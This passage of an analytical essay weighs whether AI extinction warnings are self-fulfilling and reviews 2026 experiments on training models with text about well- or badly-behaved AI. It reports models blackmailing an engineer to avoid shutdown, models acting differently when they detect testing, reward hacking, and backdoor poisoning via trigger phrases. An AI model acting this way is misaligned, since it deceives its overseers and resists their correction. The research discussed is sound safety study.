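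By 10 August, after the security incidents, lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Incidents therefore explain most of what governments and companies have done, while the proposal that depends most on believing the extinction forecast has not become law.

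### Why a successful warning would look mistaken

If AI has not killed everyone by 2036, that will be only weak evidence that Hubinger was wrong, though many people will say he was. A 10 percent risk leaves a 90 percent chance of survival even if nobody acts to reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent, as an alarmed expert believes, or 0.1 percent, as a sceptic does. Surviving the decade should lower our confidence in the alarmed expert only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If safety measures had cut the higher risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, our confidence should fall by only half a percentage point.

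Nor could the opposite result settle the argument, because after an extinction nobody would be left to concede it.

The year 2000 computer bug caused a dispute of this kind. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

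The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the work had been unnecessary. Countries and small firms that did little fared about as well as those that prepared thoroughly, so waiting and repairing whatever failed would usually have been cheaper. Defenders of the repairs, such as the British computer scientist Martyn Thomas, answered that engineers had found and fixed many serious faults. Countries that started late also relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected. Some faults were missed, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate mothers' ages. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

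Both sides of the Y2K debate may be partly right, since some repairs could have been vital and others a waste. They could argue from evidence, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see whether an unrepaired program failed, and economists could later compare how countries fared. Warnings about superintelligence can't be tested in either way, because engineers can't simulate its arrival by changing a date, and there is no world where everyone ignored the warnings to compare with ours.

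The best available substitute is to look for failures that people catch in time. If the new auditors find models that deceive their developers or try to escape, and the developers have to fix them, the warnings will look better founded even though nobody was hurt. Years of thorough audits that found nothing would count against the warnings. But an audit can mislead if a model behaves well only while somebody is watching. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them.

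### Véliz's objection

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the public should not have given the warnings so much attention. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026), she advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence supports it and who gains if people believe it. She argues that most predictions are at best educated guesses, and that they are often "power plays in disguise" that contain hidden orders. For example, an executive might say he is building something terrifying and promise to control it, so that frightened people give him more power. Believing him uncritically is "obeying in advance".

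Her argument is close to O'Sullivan's, and it fits an executive with shares to sell better than it fits Coxon. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit from a general rise in AI companies' value, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to raise its share price. He also gave his order openly, asking laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions".

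Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so they have a clearer conflict of interest. But the executive in Véliz's example promises to control the danger, whereas Hubinger said that his employer didn't know how to.

Véliz also seems to have merged the two forecasts. The claim she discusses, that there is "more than a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by 2030", combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and is considerably more alarming than what Hubinger wrote.

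Véliz's questions about motive are worth asking, but they can't settle whether the danger is real, because people can profit from warning about a real danger. She is more persuasive when she objects to technology companies choosing which questions the public discusses. Coxon partly agrees with her. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports his view that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build superintelligence. They differ over what to do, because Véliz wants AI that respects privacy and autonomy and does not want to slow AI down in general.

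### Warnings as advertisements

A claim that AI could kill everyone implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and some readers will care more about the power than the danger. Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of whether extinction warnings work as advertising. Its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. On 9 September, before investors had much time to react to Coxon, Nolan reported that the company might be worth nearly $2 trillion when it sold shares. It closed its first day of trading in November at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).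 If the warnings worked as advertising, the effect was too small to see. But many other things moved AI shares that autumn, and years of similar warnings may already have raised investors' expectations.

The attraction of dangerous technology is easier to see in governments. While the White House was trying to limit access to Mythos, other officials were working to get it into more federal agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to search Microsoft's products for flaws. These officials and the NSA were responding to what the model could do, not to a forecast. But a forecast of superintelligence describes a much greater advantage over other countries, and Vance had already responded to *AI 2027* by asking whether China would pause.

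Laboratories can draw the same conclusion about their competitors. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and raced anyway, because they expected nobody else to be as responsible. A more frightening forecast strengthens this inevitability argument, because who builds the technology seems to matter more when the possible outcome is worse. He described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among people looking for reasons to press ahead. His warning could add to that fear. It could also persuade the most worried researchers to resign, as Bengio urged a month later, and leave the work to colleagues who worry less.

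## Predictions of AI misbehaviour in the text that trains AI

People write warnings about AI for other people, but developers also train AI models on those warnings. A forecast that AI will deceive its makers could therefore help cause the deception without changing any human decision. Moore's Law could not have worked this way, because chips are not trained on text.

### How a model could learn from a forecast

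Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows rules. Some developers add a stage in between, called midtraining, which uses a smaller amount of selected text.

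A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If the text begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes an engineer about to switch the assistant off, the model continues with what the AIs in its training data would probably do. Many of those AIs come from novels, films, safety research and forecasts in which the AI resists. If post-training never covers such a situation, the model may fall back on what it learned from those texts.

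Belief matters much less for AI models than for human readers. An investor has to take a forecast at least half seriously before acting on it, but a model can learn the same pattern from fiction as from a forecast. A disclaimer may not help much. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models failed to learn the negations in their training documents.

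Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. (An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended.) Turner thought the evidence was suggestive and asked for experiments to measure the effect in existing models and then compare remedies. He has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

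People who discuss the hypothesis often use the word "hyperstition", which the philosopher Nick Land coined in 1995 from "hyper" and "superstition". It means an idea that makes itself real, so it covers far more than AI training and would include Merton's rumour about the bank.

### The pretraining experiments

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced documents that discussed AI or hostile thinking machines, about 9 percent of the total, with other text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents,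 such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations.

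The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The researchers told the models "You are an AI assistant" before measuring the figures after post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
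| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

Documents about well-behaved AI made a large difference, even on the textbook questions. About four-fifths of their advantage over ordinary text on the matched questions remained after post-training. But this post-training was an easy test, because its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and it lowered the ordinary model's rate by only four points.

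The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rates of 45 and 51 percent are close to the 50 percent that guessing would give, so they could come largely from small models that barely understood the questions. On the textbook questions, the extra documents about badly behaved AI made no difference before post-training. After post-training, the model that had seen them misbehaved less than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They could not explain why the same model had already begun to improve during midtraining, while they were still giving it bad examples at the same rate.

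The timing of the bad examples seems to matter. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the models chose the bad action on 67 and 74 percent of the matched questions, well above chance. After post-training they still did so on 47 and 48 percent, compared with 41 percent for the ordinary model. So training on bad examples can make a model worse, at least if they come late in training. Forecasts on the web are normally scattered throughout pretraining. The model trained with the bad examples scattered in this way ended up better than the ordinary one.

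The filtering experiment comes closest to testing the effect of real public discussion, because the researchers removed text that people had written. Filtering cut the rate from 45 to 31 percent. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as predictions of disaster, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing forecasts. The filtered model also scored worse on tests for traits such as narcissism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to random. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, since each took about 20,000 hours of computing time on an advanced AI chip.

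### Larger models and further training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to repeat the result on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

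The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice's own questions, though with smaller gaps. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The models' average scores did not differ significantly when they worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. In conversation, both models trained on Tice's documents did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and the model trained on bad examples behaved best on one benchmark.

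OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents may have helped more than how the AIs in them behaved. If so, a story like *AI 2027* could make a model slightly safer by teaching it what developers are worried about. That is speculative, and 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few to show a lasting effect.

Anthropic had more success with a different set of documents. In 2025 it had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional office to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this behaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats. They argue that when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved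 more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned to expect this from science fiction, though they did not test that by retraining the model without the science fiction. They wrote new stories in which AIs followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and trained models on these together with documents about the constitution. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The stories also narrated the AI's thinking, so that a model could learn the reasons for a decision as well as the decision.

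Reasons also mattered in ordinary post-training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to do wrong in dilemmas much like those in the tests. This cut the rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training the model to advise people who faced dilemmas themselves worked best, bringing the rate close to zero using a small fraction as much text.

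The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiments but mostly faded in OpenAI's. The two companies used different documents, but they also used reinforcement learning for different purposes. Anthropic used it to make the model harmless, and OpenAI used it to make the model good at reasoning. Favourable text may therefore help safety training work but be unable to replace it.

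Experiments by Baines and colleagues support this reading. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by lowest cost. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing clerks who obey the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the two methods later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But if the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice in just 164 of those examples, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

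The reverse also happened. A model trained on descriptions of profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, and 164 contrary examples cut this to 46 percent. If bad expectations from science fiction or forecasts are as easy to change, developers can probably override them with a few good examples of the right kind. By the same logic, stories about well-behaved AI will offer little protection if post-training accidentally rewards cheating.

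Even deliberate training may not carry over to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test, its test results improved but its results in separate audits did not. If such concentrated training can fail to carry over, predictions of misbehaviour scattered through the training text seem unlikely to determine a model's character by themselves.

However, researchers have found that models trained on material that is unsafe in one narrow way, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, sometimes misbehave in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this with documents about well-behaved AI, but failed.

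### Whether a real forecast could have this effect

None of these researchers compared models trained with and without *AI 2027*, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any real forecast. Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a source of test questions, which shows that it contains the kind of situation they were worried about, but not that it made any model behave worse.

A single text is also a very small part of the training data. As a rough guess, *AI 2027* is 50,000 tokens long, and its quotations, summaries and reposts add up to 1,000 copies. That would be 50 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. They added 100 times as much text about badly behaved AI and got mixed results. For a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the share from *AI 2027* would be 0.0005 percent.

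A text's share of the training data may be the wrong measure of its influence, though. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, however much other text it trains on. Attackers usually tie the behaviour to a rare phrase, so no other text affects how the model responds to that phrase, whereas *AI 2027* competes with everything else people have written about AI. Thousands of warnings, stories and news articles could also have an effect together, even if no single one mattered.

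AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, responds to the charge in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It accepts that models can learn bad behaviour from descriptions of it, but says its own writing adds very little to the problem. It cites an experiment in which a model trained on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) became more likely to do it. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour then sharply reduced the cheating. AI Futures Project concludes that the effect usually requires a very prominent prophecy and little or no later training against it.

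The authors have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the 2026 experiments mostly support it. Harm was clearest when Tice and colleagues concentrated bad examples at the end of training, and the effects of such documents faded in OpenAI's reasoning models. The main exception is Anthropic's account of blackmail, in which Claude still drew on old stories after extensive post-training because that training had missed a whole kind of situation. Developers keep giving models new kinds of work, so there will be more such gaps.

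To measure a real forecast's effect, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the forecast and everything written about it, then give both the same post-training. They could then observe the counterfactual directly, which a historian asking whether OpenAI would have existed without Bostrom cannot do. But with a text as small as *AI 2027*, the difference might be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. A more practical test would be to remove the whole genre of AI warnings while keeping neutral text about AI.

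### Filtering, adding text or writing less

Developers worried about this could filter the warnings out of the training data. In Tice's experiment, filtering barely reduced general ability. But a model trained on little information about how AI can go wrong may fail to detect danger in a request or in its own plans, and it would be less useful to safety researchers.

Adding favourable text worked better than filtering. Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices on the matched questions to 9 percent without filtering and 4 percent with it. After post-training, the rates were 12 and 11 percent, so filtering made almost no difference. The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The added documents often described an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, which filtered training text would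 rarely include.

The kind of text also matters. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, awarded Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. Silverbook's group, Hyperstition, later supplied stories for Tice's experiments, but the fiction worked much less well than short documents about specific dilemmas. Another batch was made up of old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that their small models could not apply a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories, which were written for larger models and explained the AI's reasons, were more effective.

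Such documents are self-fulfilling forecasts by design. A developer writes that its AI is honest before this is reliably true, and trains the AI on the claim to make it true. If the training falls short, the model may learn to describe a character it doesn't have. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap of this kind in models that gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

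Developers could also teach a model to treat the warnings as descriptions of something other than its normal behaviour, rather than removing them or outweighing them with better stories. Edward Young, who works with some of Tice's co-authors, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token, but behave well otherwise. The bad behaviour stayed largely within that mode.

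All these remedies leave the warnings available to people. Writing fewer warnings would withhold them from people too, and would achieve little unless a great many authors took part. Careful authors would be the most likely to stop, while films and novels about murderous machines would keep appearing. Some writers have proposed asking developers to have their data-collection programs skip certain websites. People could still read those sites, but not every developer would comply.

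Warnings can also be valuable because they are vivid. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the purpose of the blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The same description could end up in the training data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by running their tests on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the experiment. Withholding the experiment from everyone would have deprived policymakers of a clear example in order to prevent an effect that developers can measure and train against.

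There is a stronger case for withholding technical details than for withholding forecasts. Tice and colleagues note that a detailed account of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. Few people outside the field need that information, and researchers could share it among themselves without publishing it online. An official deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know that a model might deceive its developers, but not exactly how they would catch it.
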